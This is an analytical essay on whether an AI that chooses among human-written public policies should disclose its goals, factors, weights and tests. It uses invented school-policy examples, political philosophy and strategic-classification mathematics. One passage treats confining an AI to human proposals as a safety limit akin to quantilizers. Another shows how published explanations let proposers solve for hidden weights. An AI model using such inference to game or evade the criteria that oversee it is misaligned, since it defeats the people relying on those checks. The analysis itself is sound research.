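# Should an AI That Selects Public Policies Publish Its Selection Criteria?

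## What is at stake when an AI chooses among proposed policies

An AI could play a limited part in government by choosing among policies that people write. Here, a person or organisation that submits a policy is called a proposer, and the submitted policies form the menu. The AI, called the selector, ranks the policies on the menu and picks the winner. It cannot write policies, and no minister, parliament or court overrides its choice. It ranks policies by its selection criteria, which are the goals it pursues, the factors it considers, the weight it gives each factor and the tests it applies.

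Residents have to live under the policy the AI selects, so they have a claim to know why it was selected. But if the selection criteria are public, proposers can read them too and write policies that score well without being good.

No government has an AI that selects public policies. Albania comes nearest in name with its AI "minister", Diella, which presented a new model of public procurement in November 2026 (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). According to the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will oversee how officials write specifications, set spending ceilings and evaluate bids, but people will still make the decisions. AI had more control in a small British case, where a tool rejected half of the proposals in a cybersecurity research call before anyone had read them (Times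 Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Academics protested, and within days CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

The reason to confine an AI to human proposals is that it might otherwise choose a dangerous solution nobody foresaw. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves under stated conditions that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed, imperfect goal about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount prevents this and still yields valuable results. Restricting the AI to a list of human proposals is one possible limit. It is similar to the "quantilizer" in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an AI that picks at random from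 the best-scoring few per cent of the actions a person might plausibly take.

An AI limited to choosing among proposed policies cannot supply a good policy that nobody thought to propose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly cites a significant loss of performance as a reason to doubt a related family of limits on how hard an AI may optimise. Limiting the AI to proposed policies also protects residents only while the proposals resemble what people would have proposed anyway. If proposers know the criteria and search hard for whatever scores best, they reintroduce the kind of search that the limit is meant to prevent.

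### An invented example: choosing a school policy

Residents want school policies that help students learn, but learning is hard to measure. A selector therefore needs a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality that matters. In a hypothetical example, it might rank school policies by the rise in exam pass rates.

Suppose an AI chooses between two education proposals by their effect on pass rates. Proposal A raises learning by 6 units and pass rates by 6. Proposal B raises learning by 4 and pass rates by 5. While the criterion is secret, the AI picks A, which happens to be the better policy. Then the criterion becomes public, and B's author moves money from teaching to making exams easier.

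| | Rise in learning | Rise in pass rates (the score) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 6 | 6 |
| Proposal B, criterion secret | 4 | 5 |
| Proposal B, criterion public | 2 | 8 |

The selector now picks B, by 8 to 6, and residents get 2 units of learning instead of 6.

B's author was gaming: changing a proposal so that it scores better without becoming better. (Here it became worse.) Improvement is changing a proposal so that it scores better because it has become better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the distinction into a formula. In their model people know the decision rule and change whatever features pay off after the cost of changing them. Let Y be the true quality. The improvement that a rule brings about is then

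I = E[Y after people adapt] − E[Y before],

where E is the average over everyone who faces the rule. If I is above zero the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For the two school policies, average learning falls from 5 to 4, so I = −1.

Residents lost 4 units, though, and the gap between 1 and 4 matters because a selector adopts one policy for everybody. A hiring filter or a credit score judges each applicant separately, so an average over applicants fairly summarizes the damage. Half of the residents' loss comes from the change B's author made, which lowered B's value from 4 to 2. The other half comes from B replacing A, which was 2 units better than B even before the change.

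Miller and colleagues show that a rule that scores only an effect, such as pass rates, can still improve its cause, such as learning, if the easiest way to change the effect involves working on the cause as well. Suppose that an independent board sets the exams and B's author cannot change them. Better teaching may then be the easiest way to raise the pass rate. If B's author improves teaching and raises both learning and pass rates by 7, the selector picks B and residents gain a unit from the same disclosure. However, whoever designs the criteria has to know what causes what, and how hard each change is for a proposer. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure itself.

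In practice, a change is not always clearly either gaming or improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) includes both gaming and probable improvement in a single model, and which changes count as manipulation depends on the rule in force. Exam practice, for example, teaches children something but raises their marks by more than their learning alone would.

### Why a proposer can game more than an applicant can

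People can game an algorithm only if it relies on a loose proxy. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) separates three layers at which an algorithm can be loose, using parole as an example. Recorded data are a proxy for the facts about a prisoner, and a clerk may have mistyped the number of arrests. A formula uses those facts as a proxy for the likelihood of rearrest. Rearrest is a proxy for violent crime, which is what the parole board cares about.

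A prisoner has some influence over the first two layers, for instance by behaving well in prison because the formula counts it. A prisoner cannot influence the third layer, the board's use of rearrest as a sign of violent crime, and gains no advantage from knowing about it. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision makers should generally publish the outcome measure, since the people subject to a decision ordinarily cannot game it and the public can then debate whether it is sensible. They also think the fear of gaming is overblown as a blanket argument for secrecy.

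In Cofone and Strandburg's account, the outcome measure is the safest thing to disclose. This seems right for most of the systems they had in mind, but it does not hold for an AI that selects policies. Someone who writes a school policy can rewrite the exam, which changes how pass rates relate to learning. Unlike a prisoner, someone who proposes a policing law can change what counts as grounds for arrest. Publishing the outcome measure may therefore be risky when the people being assessed write the rules that produce the measurements.

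### What goes wrong under secrecy

Secrecy would have prevented residents from losing 4 units of learning in the example. Its drawback appears when the selector compares A with a third invented proposal, C, whose author does not know how the selector scores proposals and sincerely believes that exams are too hard. C raises learning by 1 and pass rates by 7. The selector picks C over A, and residents lose 5 units of learning even though nobody has gamed the criteria.

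If the criterion had been public, any teacher could have objected that pass rates can rise while children learn very little. When it is secret, residents see that C won but not why, so they cannot tell a bad criterion from a good one they dislike, and the selector applies it again next year. Because the numbers in this example are invented, it cannot establish which of the two losses would be larger in practice, but it does show that hiding a bad proxy protects it only against people who would exploit it on purpose.

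Secrecy may also keep a bad proxy in use for longer. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision maker worried about gaming can either hide a loose proxy or invest in a tighter one, and chooses according to its own interests, which may differ from society's. If outsiders cannot see the pass-rate rule, the people who set up and maintain the AI selector face little pressure to find a better measure of learning.

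Residents can also lose public justification, which means giving reasons for a decision that those subject to it can know and assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* roughly describes the underlying idea as the view that no regime is legitimate unless it is reasonable from every individual's point of view, and adds that this wording hides considerable ambiguity. On most readings, residents would need some access to the reasons for a decision to judge it. The philosophical case for publicity, the openness of public rules and reasons, builds on that need.

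### Six things to publish or withhold

"The criteria" is too broad a term for deciding what to disclose, because it covers at least six things that could each be public or secret. These differ in how useful they are to a proposer who wants to game the selection and to a resident who wants to object to it. The table continues the school example, with some invented details added.

| What | In the school example | Use to a gaming proposer | Use to a resident |
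|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Children should learn more | Little, unless the goal already names a measure | Can dispute the aim |
| The factors | Pass rates and cost | Shows which numbers to inflate | Can object that passes are not learning |
| The weights | Pass rates 70%, cost 30% | Shows which number repays the effort | Can dispute the trade-off |
| The tests | The model that forecasts pass rates, and the checks on a proposal's figures | Shows how to slip past them | Experts can look for errors |
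| The reasons for a past decision | A won because its pass rates rose by 6 against B's 5 | Gives clues to the factors and weights | Can contest that decision |
| The fact that an AI decides | "An AI ranks the proposals" | Suggests writing for a machine reader | Knows what kind of decision maker to question |

The first four rows make up the selection criteria. Full disclosure means publishing all of them, no disclosure means withholding all of them, and partial disclosure means publishing only some, sharing them all with only certain people, or publishing them all later. These options can be combined, for example by publishing the goal and the factors but showing the weights and the tests only to an auditor.

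The last two rows are separate decisions. The selector's operators could publish every weight and let proposers believe that a human committee applies them, or they could announce that an AI makes the selection and publish nothing else. An honest explanation of why A beat B in a past decision reveals a factor, and after enough explanations a careful proposer can estimate the weights too. Even without explanations, anyone can learn something about the criteria by comparing the winners with the losers.

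### How a governing AI differs from existing systems

Nobody has built an AI that selects public policies, so the evidence has to come from other systems in which people adapt to a rule, such as grant competitions, credit scores and parole. A governing AI would differ from these systems in four ways, most of which make gaming a greater worry than this evidence suggests.

The groups proposing policies to the AI would be few and powerful. Cofone and Strandburg expect the complexity of machine-learning systems to hinder gaming, which is plausible for a loan applicant with one application and little time to study the system. It is less plausible for a ministry, an industry association or a large company, which has a large stake in the outcome and can pay analysts to study the selector for months. A small number of proposers could also coordinate, for example by agreeing not to compete on the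 same policy.

A party or a lobby would submit policies year after year and learn from each result, whereas a prisoner may face the parole formula only once or twice. This repetition also weakens one of the arguments for confining the AI, since ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. But the selector's operators would learn too, and could revise a criterion once they saw how proposers responded to it.

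AI would help write the proposals, as it already does for research grants. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each grant abstract a language model had modified, using confidential submissions from two large American universities and public records of awards. Among proposals by the same researcher, those with more AI involvement more closely resembled what the agency had funded the year before. At the National Institutes of Health, high AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher than low involvement. There was no detectable link at the National Science Foundation.

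These are correlations, and the reviewers were people. It is also unclear whether the NIH proposals had improved or only looked better. The funded projects with more AI involvement produced about 5% more papers early on, but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. Still, if AI tools pull proposals towards past winners, they may recover part of a hidden criterion without anybody publishing it. Funders are already changing their procedures. UKRI, the British public research funder, plans to limit applications where it expects many, test an initial triage, and interview applicants for higher-risk awards.

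An AI that selects public policies makes few decisions, and each one binds everyone. A lender that discovers applicants have gamed its lending rule has made some bad loans among many good ones, and can tighten the rule for next month's applicants. If the AI has chosen a policy of easier school exams, some children will have left school before anyone measures what they failed to learn. Because nobody may overrule the AI, any correction has to wait until the next round of selection.

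## Philosophical arguments for public reasons and for secrecy

A selector's operators can publish its criteria before anyone writes a proposal, or they can give reasons after the AI has decided. Publishing in advance invites gaming far more directly than explaining afterwards, because proposers can tailor a proposal to a criterion only if they know it while writing. If residents have a claim only to reasons after a decision, the operators can keep a good deal secret beforehand without wronging them.

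Most philosophers who have argued about publicity had human governments in mind, and few distinguished between these two times. It takes some work to determine what their arguments would require of an AI.

### Principles that could survive an announcement

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. To apply the test, one imagines announcing the maxim to everybody and asks whether the announcement would defeat its purpose. For example, a large state that plans to swallow a small neighbour cannot announce the plan, because other small states would unite against it. Kant took this as a sign that the plan is unjust, because he thought a policy could be bound to provoke opposition from everyone only if it threatened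 everyone with injustice.

A selector that ranks school policies by pass rates seems to fail Kant's publicity test. Once its operators announce the criterion, a proposer can make the exams easier, and the ranking then stops picking out good policies. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that if the police announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, they will find nobody there, and this does not make the raid unjust. The result depends on how generally one words the maxim. "Raid the mafia on Tuesday" fails, while "raid criminals without warning" passes. Similarly, "rank by pass rates" fails, while "hide a scoring test when proposers could exploit it" passes. Kant gave no rule for choosing the wording, so an official with something to hide can usually find a version general enough to pass.

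The philosopher David Luban suggested a repair, under which a policy's inability to survive publicity counts against it only if whatever would defeat it has some moral justification. Small states that unite against a conqueror have such a justification, unlike mafiosi who go into hiding. For a selector, the question is then why a criterion would fail if people knew it. If proposers would rig the exams, keeping the criterion secret is no sign of injustice. But if parents would refuse to have their schools run on pass rates, the operators are hiding something parents have a right to object to. Both may well be true, and the operators will then prefer to talk about the rigging rather than the parents' objection.

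Kant's test also rules out less as a ruler's power grows. Kant himself noted that a ruler with irresistible power can openly announce that rebels will die, because nobody can stop him. An AI that no one may overrule is in much the same position, since residents who hated a published criterion could not stop the AI from applying it. However, Kant used the test only to show that a maxim is wrong, and did not treat passing it as proof that a maxim is right.

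It is also only a thought experiment about an ideal, rational public, and an official can pass it without publishing anything. John Rawls asked for more. He thought principles of justice must work as a public standard, and he wanted everyone to know the rules and to know that everyone else knows them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a public standard must not rely on anybody's ignorance of the principles. People must also be able to work out what the principles require from information they can get, and to verify, at least in aggregate, that others comply.

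His followers defend this by arguing that people have an interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. They add that citizens who can see one another keeping to fair terms enjoy a kind of civic friendship, much as players in an orchestra need to hear each other to take pride in the performance. They also argue that people tend to keep supporting institutions they can see are just, although this last claim is psychological and evidence could overturn it.

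A selector would violate Rawls's condition if its operators told parents that it was choosing for learning while it actually chose for low spending. It is less clear whether the condition covers weights and tests. Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a society's main institutions, and a fair competition can have public rules and unseen contents, as when pupils know the syllabus but haven't seen the exam paper. On this reading, the goal and the factors have to be public in advance, but the tests can stay hidden. Rawls also had a stricter condition, full publicity. *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (Kogelmann, 2021) describes it as requiring that people in a just society have access, in some sense, to everything in the philosopher's own theorising. It is hard to see what a selector could keep secret under that condition.

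Rawls's condition also affects which criteria a designer would choose, and this can make gaming worse. He argued that justice should govern the distribution of goods such as rights and income rather than welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for citizens to check. By the same reasoning, a selector's designers would tend to choose pass rates, which any parent can look up, over learning. But the figures that are easiest for parents to check are often loose proxies that a proposer can inflate. A measure of learning that is harder to check, such as an expert panel's judgement of pupils' work, might resist gaming better but meet Rawls's condition less well.

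### Power that people can check

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) gives the argument that bears most directly on a governing AI.

1. Good results do not by themselves justify power over other people. Unless the stakes are overwhelming, whoever holds power must also exercise it by proper procedures (legitimacy) and have a right to hold it (authority).
2. Power has legitimacy and authority only if the people who authorise it can tell that it does.
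3. They can tell only if the powerful are able to explain how they decide.
4. So anyone who governs with a computer system must be able to explain its decisions to the political community.

Premise 2 is the most open to challenge, since a ruler could presumably follow every proper procedure in secret. Lazar answers that legitimate procedures exist partly to preserve equality between those who hold power and those who do not, and that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not in an equal relationship. He also compares authorising someone to use power in secret to consenting to an act without knowing what it is. Finally, he imagines a town that chooses 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish the next morning, nobody can establish that the constable has any authority. Lazar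 concludes that the town has failed to confer it.

The example of the constables is convincing, but it shows only that people must be able to verify who decides. The comparison with consent does apply to the selection criteria. If residents authorise an AI "to improve learning" without knowing that it will count exam passes, their authorisation is poorly informed. They need the criteria to know what they have let the AI do, not to obey them, since the criteria bind the AI and not the residents. For that purpose, they need to know which factors the AI considers. The goal alone is too little, and the exact weights are probably more than necessary. Unfortunately, publishing the factors also lets proposers see which numbers to inflate.

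Lazar asks for openness both before and after a decision. The powerful must follow clear rules that the people affected know in advance, and afterwards people must be able to see the reasons for a decision, contest it, and replace the decision makers if necessary. His example is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of notices demanding the repayment of welfare benefits. The system averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done, and this emerged only when its victims sued.

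He concedes that some systems would be too easy to game if people knew how they worked. But he says this objection applies most strongly to explaining a system to the people it judges, who will change their behaviour. Officials owe the explanation to the political community, and they can give it to the community's representatives in a secure setting. An army need not explain its use of AI to the enemy it is fighting, but it should explain it to the representatives of the civilians it protects.

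This works for an army because the enemy is outside the community. The people who write policies are inside it, and many of them are the representatives. A party whose members receive a confidential briefing on the selector's weights could use them to write a school policy and submit it to the AI the following month. The reply holds only if the people who hear the explanation are barred from submitting proposals or advising those who do, which excludes most of the people who normally hold governments to account. It is also hard to reconcile with his own standard that any reasonably competent member of the community should be able to determine whether power is legitimate, because residents would have to rely on their representatives' word.

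One objection is that results matter more than reasons. Most patients, for example, would take a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that government often lacks three features of medicine: trials can verify that the drug works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A government cannot trial a constitution or most foreign policy, but it can sometimes trial a school policy in a few districts before adopting it. Where it does, the case for demanding an explanation of the choice is somewhat weaker.

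Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari reach a related conclusion from Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy. Christiano holds that a state must treat citizens as equals in a way they can see, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misjudge each other's interests. Beckman and colleagues argue that when public administration and the courts use machine learning, decisions must serve the democratic lawmaker's ends and rest on reasons that connect the case to those ends, and the people subject to the decisions must have access to those reasons.

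Part of their case against machine learning is that penalizing someone for statistical reasons wrongs that individual. The police may fine a motorist for the speed they measured, but not for driving the kind of sports car that speeders tend to drive. This objection does not carry over to policy selection, because a choice between two school policies is a forecast about thousands of children and has to rest on statistics whoever makes it. Their condition about the lawmaker matters more for a selector than for a tax office, which applies laws that a parliament has passed. A selector chooses the policy with no parliament above it, so it can serve a democratic lawmaker's ends only if some democratic body has already set its goal in public.

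Beckman and colleagues do allow that an opaque system can be legitimate, provided that citizens have access to the reasons for introducing it and can appeal to a body that does not itself use machine learning and that gives public reasons. An AI that nobody may overrule would fail the appeal condition, however much its operators published.

Human officials are opaque too. Nobody can look inside a minister's head, and the reasons a minister gives may be a rationalisation, so if legitimacy requires explanation, perhaps no government has ever been legitimate. Lazar replies that he is asking for explanations of what an institution did, not of anyone's state of mind. An institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale its officials presented, whether it treated like cases alike and who had the authority to decide. Beckman and colleagues add that public decisions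 have always contained steps that nobody explains. A police officer who recognises a suspect's face, for example, can say little more than that. The public therefore loses something only when a machine takes over a step for which officials used to give reasons, and choosing between policies is surely one of those.

These replies concern procedure, but a record of procedure does not show which features of proposal A led the AI to prefer it. An AI can write a fluent rationale for choosing A even if that rationale does not match the computation behind the choice. However, an auditor can change a single feature of proposal A, rerun the selection and see whether A still wins, which is not possible with a cabinet of ministers. This test is close to the robustness checks that Lazar wants.

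### When secrecy does good

Some rules work less well once people know about them. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who judged conduct by its effect on total happiness, compared lying with celibacy. It would be a disaster if everyone lied or everyone stayed celibate, but a little of either may do no harm. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people will still want to marry, but it is less safe to announce that lying is sometimes fine, because the announcement would weaken the reluctance that keeps lying rare. Publishing a criterion that only roughly tracks its goal carries a similar risk. Pass rates, for example, may track learning well enough until people set out to raise them for their own sake.

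Sidgwick went further and thought that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should "itself be kept comparatively secret". An AI that selects policies does not need this extra secrecy. Its operators can admit that they use a hidden scoring test and keep most of the benefit of hiding it, because proposers who know only that the test exists still cannot tailor their proposals to it.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. He objected to the idea of an enlightened elite ruling everyone else by principles it keeps from them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if consequences determine what is right, and some acts have good consequences only when hardly anyone hears of them, then it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly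 or to advocate. Brad Hooker, whose theory they had criticised, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). His theory requires moral rules to be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. Williams's side of the argument may be weaker than it looks, because Kogelmann (2021), in *Government House Moral Theory*, tried to derive from Williams's work a general ban on officials hiding their real reasons and concluded that none of the arguments succeeds.

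Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about morality, their argument defends only acts that stay secret. Sidgwick likewise limited his boldest claim to cases where one can reasonably expect perfect secrecy. A selector's operators cannot reasonably expect that, since proposers can study its choices year after year. Secrecy also protects the operators from correction, and they are the ones who judge whether it is best for everyone.

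In 1984, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished between conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, and decision rules, which tell officials how to judge. He imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each group hearing only its own rules. The law could then tell the public that threats never excuse a crime, so that people resist threats as hard as they can, and tell judges to acquit someone who gave in to a threat that few could have withstood. He argued that real criminal law achieves some of this separation.

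A selector's operators could also tell proposers one thing and the AI another. They could ask proposers for policies that help children learn, but set the AI to rank those policies by forecast pass rates and cost. As long as the ranking criteria stay secret, an ambitious proposer has little to go on except the stated goal, and may as well pursue it. But this kind of secrecy keeps rules from ordinary people much better than from people with lawyers, and an industry association will learn more about the criteria than a teacher will. Rules meant only for officials can also grow into a hidden body of law. According to *Secret Law* (2018), secret rules, directives and legal interpretations have governed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings.

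Kogelmann, in *Secret Government*, argues that the arguments against openness are as strong as those for it. Its chapter *Democracy Thrives in Darkness* (2021) proposes that legislators vote by secret ballot, as citizens do, for the sake of political equality. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) explains how secrecy would deter lobbyists from buying influence. A lobbyist who gives money to a legislator expects help with a bill, but no court will enforce the bargain. The lobbyist enforces it by watching what the legislator does and stopping payment if she does nothing. If she acts in secret, she cannot prove that she kept her side, so the lobbyist has no reason to pay.

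Little of this applies to an AI that takes no donations and never stands for election, but another part of the argument applies rather well. Published information mostly reaches people who are organised to use it. A corn subsidy is worth a great deal to each corn grower and costs the average taxpayer a dollar or two a year, so only the growers watch the legislature. Since nobody can make taxpayers care, Kogelmann would rather leave the growers equally uninformed. If a selector's weights were public, textbook and test companies would study them much more closely than most parents would.

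However, levelling down works only if no one discovers the weights. If a textbook company works them out from several years of results, it keeps its advantage while the parents remain ignorant, which is worse for political equality than publishing the weights would be.

The same book argues for deliberation behind closed doors, where people can try out ideas and change their minds. Some evidence for this comes from the committee that sets American interest rates, which in 1993 began releasing transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that governors and voting regional presidents then became less likely to voice dissent, and that members changed their views during meetings less often, so even a five-year delay was apparently too short to protect candour. But the members had reputations to protect, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how publication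 would affect an AI.

Kogelmann therefore rejects delayed transcripts. He recommends that members of a closed body publish statements that explain, justify or criticise its decision, as several framers of the US Constitution did in the Federalist Papers. So even a determined critic of open government wants reasons published after the decision. He admits that the members might lie about having considered the losing side. According to Astral Codex Ten, he proposes proportional representation as a remedy, because it would include more of the losing side among the members. This remedy is not available for a single AI, which has no members.

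### Keeping a secret openly

The main attempt at a middle position is second-order publicity, which the political theorist Thompson (1999) proposed in *Democratic Secrecy*. Under it, a government may keep something secret if it openly states and defends the decision to do so. Citizens do not need to know the dates of police raids, for example, to debate whether the police should be free to arrive unannounced. A selector's operators might similarly announce that they publish the goal and the factors but withhold the tests, explain that authors would otherwise tailor their figures to the tests, and invite objections.

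Openly acknowledged secrecy is a large improvement on the hidden secrecy Sidgwick defended, because residents can demand an end to it. They can judge some aspects of the secrecy without seeing what it hides, but not others. With a police raid, they know what kind of thing the police are hiding and why, and they soon find out whether the raid worked. With an AI selector, they can assess the claim that proposers would exploit a public test, but they cannot assess the test itself.

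Second-order publicity protects residents from needless secrecy, but not from a bad criterion that is kept secret for a good reason. In the school example, Proposal C beat a better policy without any gaming. Even if the operators had said openly that they were hiding their measure of learning to prevent gaming, and residents had found that reasonable, the AI would still have picked C. Someone other than the operators has to examine the criterion to catch this kind of problem. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, similarly argues that requiring disclosure is rarely enough, and proposes adversarial practices to check unjustified secrecy.

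Sometimes operators cannot explain why they are keeping a criterion secret without revealing it. Saying "We are hiding one factor because authors could raise it by making exams easier" reveals the factor. Governments meet this problem when someone requests a document whose mere existence is sensitive. American agencies then issue a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that the document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this defensible so long as the public has debated the legitimate grounds for such refusals and there are checks on their use. For a selector, that would mean agreeing in general terms on what operators may hide before they hide anything, although more general terms would tell residents less about any particular case.

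Somebody also has to decide what the general terms are. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, who builds on Thompson, argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that the right to know and state secrecy have a common source. A general right to information is too vague to apply until legislation specifies which information it covers, and that legislation also defines what the state may withhold. This is a reason to let a legislature decide what a selector may keep secret, rather than the operators, who may cite the risk of gaming to escape scrutiny. Parties in the legislature that submit proposals have their own interests in what is kept secret, though these probably conflict.

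*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* also attributes to Thompson the claim that secrecy is justified if it is necessary. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska later argued against relying on necessity. If a government must respect accountability only until the danger of doing so passes some threshold, officials can argue for lowering the threshold each time an unforeseen danger appears, and eventually it constrains nothing. When the British government refused to release Cabinet minutes on the invasion of Iraq, it used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner remarked that if ministers went on vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, the most significant minutes would always turn out to be exceptional.

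A selector would be prone to the same slide, because proposers keep finding new things to exploit. If operators may hide a test because someone gamed it last year, they will have as good a case for hiding the next test, and then a factor. On Mokrosinska's account, officials who act from necessity can at most be vindicated, which happens when a community looks back and finds no reason to regret what they did. Residents can reach that verdict about a hidden criterion only if the operators eventually reveal it.

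### Criteria before the proposals, reasons after the decision

The arguments differ considerably in what they would require of a selector at each time. Some entries are interpretations, because the philosophers did not discuss AI selectors.

| Argument | Before anyone writes a proposal | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's announcement test | Nothing, if the principle is one that the operators could announce | Nothing |
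| Rawls's public rules | The goal and the factors, or everything on the strict reading | Evidence that the AI kept to the rules |
| Legitimacy and authority | The goal and the factors | An explanation that people can contest |
| Reasons that serve the lawmaker's ends | The goal | The reasons for the decision |
| Esoteric morality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Separate rules for officials | The goal | Nothing that exposes the officials' rules |
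| Closed deliberation | Nothing about how members will decide | A statement of reasons |
| Second-order publicity | What kind of thing is secret, and why | A continuing defence of the secrecy |

Only the strict reading of Rawls requires the weights and tests to be public before people write their proposals. Secret laws are a standard example of injustice, but *Publicity and the Rule of Law* (2021), another chapter of Kogelmann's book, ties the requirement to publish laws to accountability. The state may hold people to account for breaking a law only if they were aware that it governed their conduct. This argument does not extend to the selection criteria, because a proposer whose policy loses has broken no law. Residents need to know the winning policy because they must obey it, but the government can publish that policy after the selection.

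For a single selection, the operators can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the goal in advance, keeping the weights and tests secret, and explaining the decision fully once the AI has made it, when it is too late for anyone to exploit the explanation. The remaining dispute is whether residents must know the factors beforehand.

If the AI selects policies every year, though, proposers can use this year's explanations to work out next year's weights, and they may need surprisingly few. Suppose the selector's score is a weighted sum of a proposal's rise in pass rates and its cost saving, and that the weights are secret. Proposal A has figures of 6 and 2, and the operators explain that it scored 4.8. Proposal B has figures of 5 and 4 and scored 4.7. Writing *w* for the weight on pass rates and *v* for the weight on cost, any proposer can set down

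6*w* + 2*v* = 4.8
5*w* + 4*v* = 4.7

and solve for *w* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.3. Two honest explanations have revealed both weights exactly. If the operators publish no scores and say only that A won, a proposer who knows the two factors and assumes that the weights add up to 1 can still deduce that *w* is more than two thirds.

A real selector would use more factors and messier forecasts, so proposers would need to see more decisions to learn as much. The operators could also explain less, saying only that A "did more for learning". That would give very little help to a proposer trying to game the criterion, but no parent could discover from it that "learning" meant exam passes. A parent who wants to object to the criterion needs the same fact that B's author needs to exploit it. If the operators give reasons only after the decision, both learn that fact on the same day, a year before the next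 selection. The parent's objection is useful only if the operators can fix the criterion within that year.

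## Mathematical models of people adapting to a known or hidden rule

How much a published criterion helps a proposer depends on how easily the proposer can change what it measures. Computer scientists and economists have modelled this, mostly with loans, exams and hiring in mind. In several of their models, publishing the criterion harms the decision-maker less than one might expect, and hiding it does more harm.

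### A rule, a response and a cost

Computer scientists call the basic model strategic classification. A decision-maker commits to a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their features, the facts that the rule uses, if the change is worth its cost, and the decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features. In symbols, a person who starts with features *x* picks new features *z* to maximise

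f(*z*) − c(*x*, *z*),

where f(*z*) is the value of the result and c(*x*, *z*) is the cost of the change.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose honest credit score is at least 50. To get a loan, applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points, for example by opening extra credit cards. If the bank publishes a pass mark of 50, everybody with an honest score of 30 or more gets a loan. A bank that expects this can publish a pass mark of 70 instead. Only people with honest scores of 50 or more will then reach the mark, so the bank makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule.

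The pass mark of 70 is a strategy-robust rule, meaning that the decision-maker sets it in advance to account for how people will adapt. Its drawback is that reliable borrowers with scores between 50 and 70 now have to inflate their scores too. The rule also works only because every applicant can add the same 20 points. If some could add 40 and others none, it would admit an unreliable borrower with a good adviser and reject a reliable one who has a score of 60 and can't raise it.

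### Why a feature that is cheap to fake should count for less

Many rules produce a score rather than a yes or a no. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, model a score that is a weighted sum of features, where people receive more the higher they score. (They also tested their method in Kenya.)

Take a single feature with honest value *x*, weight β and cost ½c(*z* − *x*)², so that each further step away from the truth costs more than the one before. The person chooses *z* to maximise

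β*z* − ½c(*z* − *x*)².

Raising *z* by one more unit earns β and costs c(*z* − *x*). The person stops when the two are equal, so *z* = *x* + β/c.

With several features, β becomes a list of weights and C a table of costs, which also records whether changing one feature makes another easier to change. The same reasoning then gives

*z* = *x* + C⁻¹β.

If the features don't interact, people change each one by β/c, where β is its weight and c is how hard it is to change. The score therefore rises by the sum of β²/c over all the features, so doubling a feature's weight quadruples the amount people add to their score by faking it.

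For example, suppose the selector scores the school policies on two features. One is the rise in pass rates, which an author can fake with little effort (c = 0.1) by making exams easier. The other is the rise in marks on a reading test that an independent board sets, which is harder to fake (c = 1). Proposal A scores 6 on both, and its author, a teacher, has no time to game either score. Proposal B scores 5 on pass rates and 4 on reading, and its author can game both.

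| | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| B's score as first written | 4.50 | 4.10 |
| What B gains by gaming | 2.75 | 0.91 |
| B's final score | 7.25 | 5.01 |

When everyone knows that the weights are equal, B's author raises pass rates by 0.5/0.1 = 5 points and reading marks by 0.5, and B wins. When everyone knows that pass rates carry a weight of only 0.1, B's author raises them by 1 point, and A wins.

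The cheap feature should not always lose this much weight, because it may carry information that the other features lack. Björkegren and colleagues' rule strikes the balance by choosing weights that minimise the average of

[*y* − β₀ − β′(*x* + C⁻¹β)]²,

where *y* is the right decision and β₀ is a constant. An ordinary regression, the standard way to fit such weights, leaves out the term C⁻¹β, so it finds the weights that would work best if nobody reacted to them.

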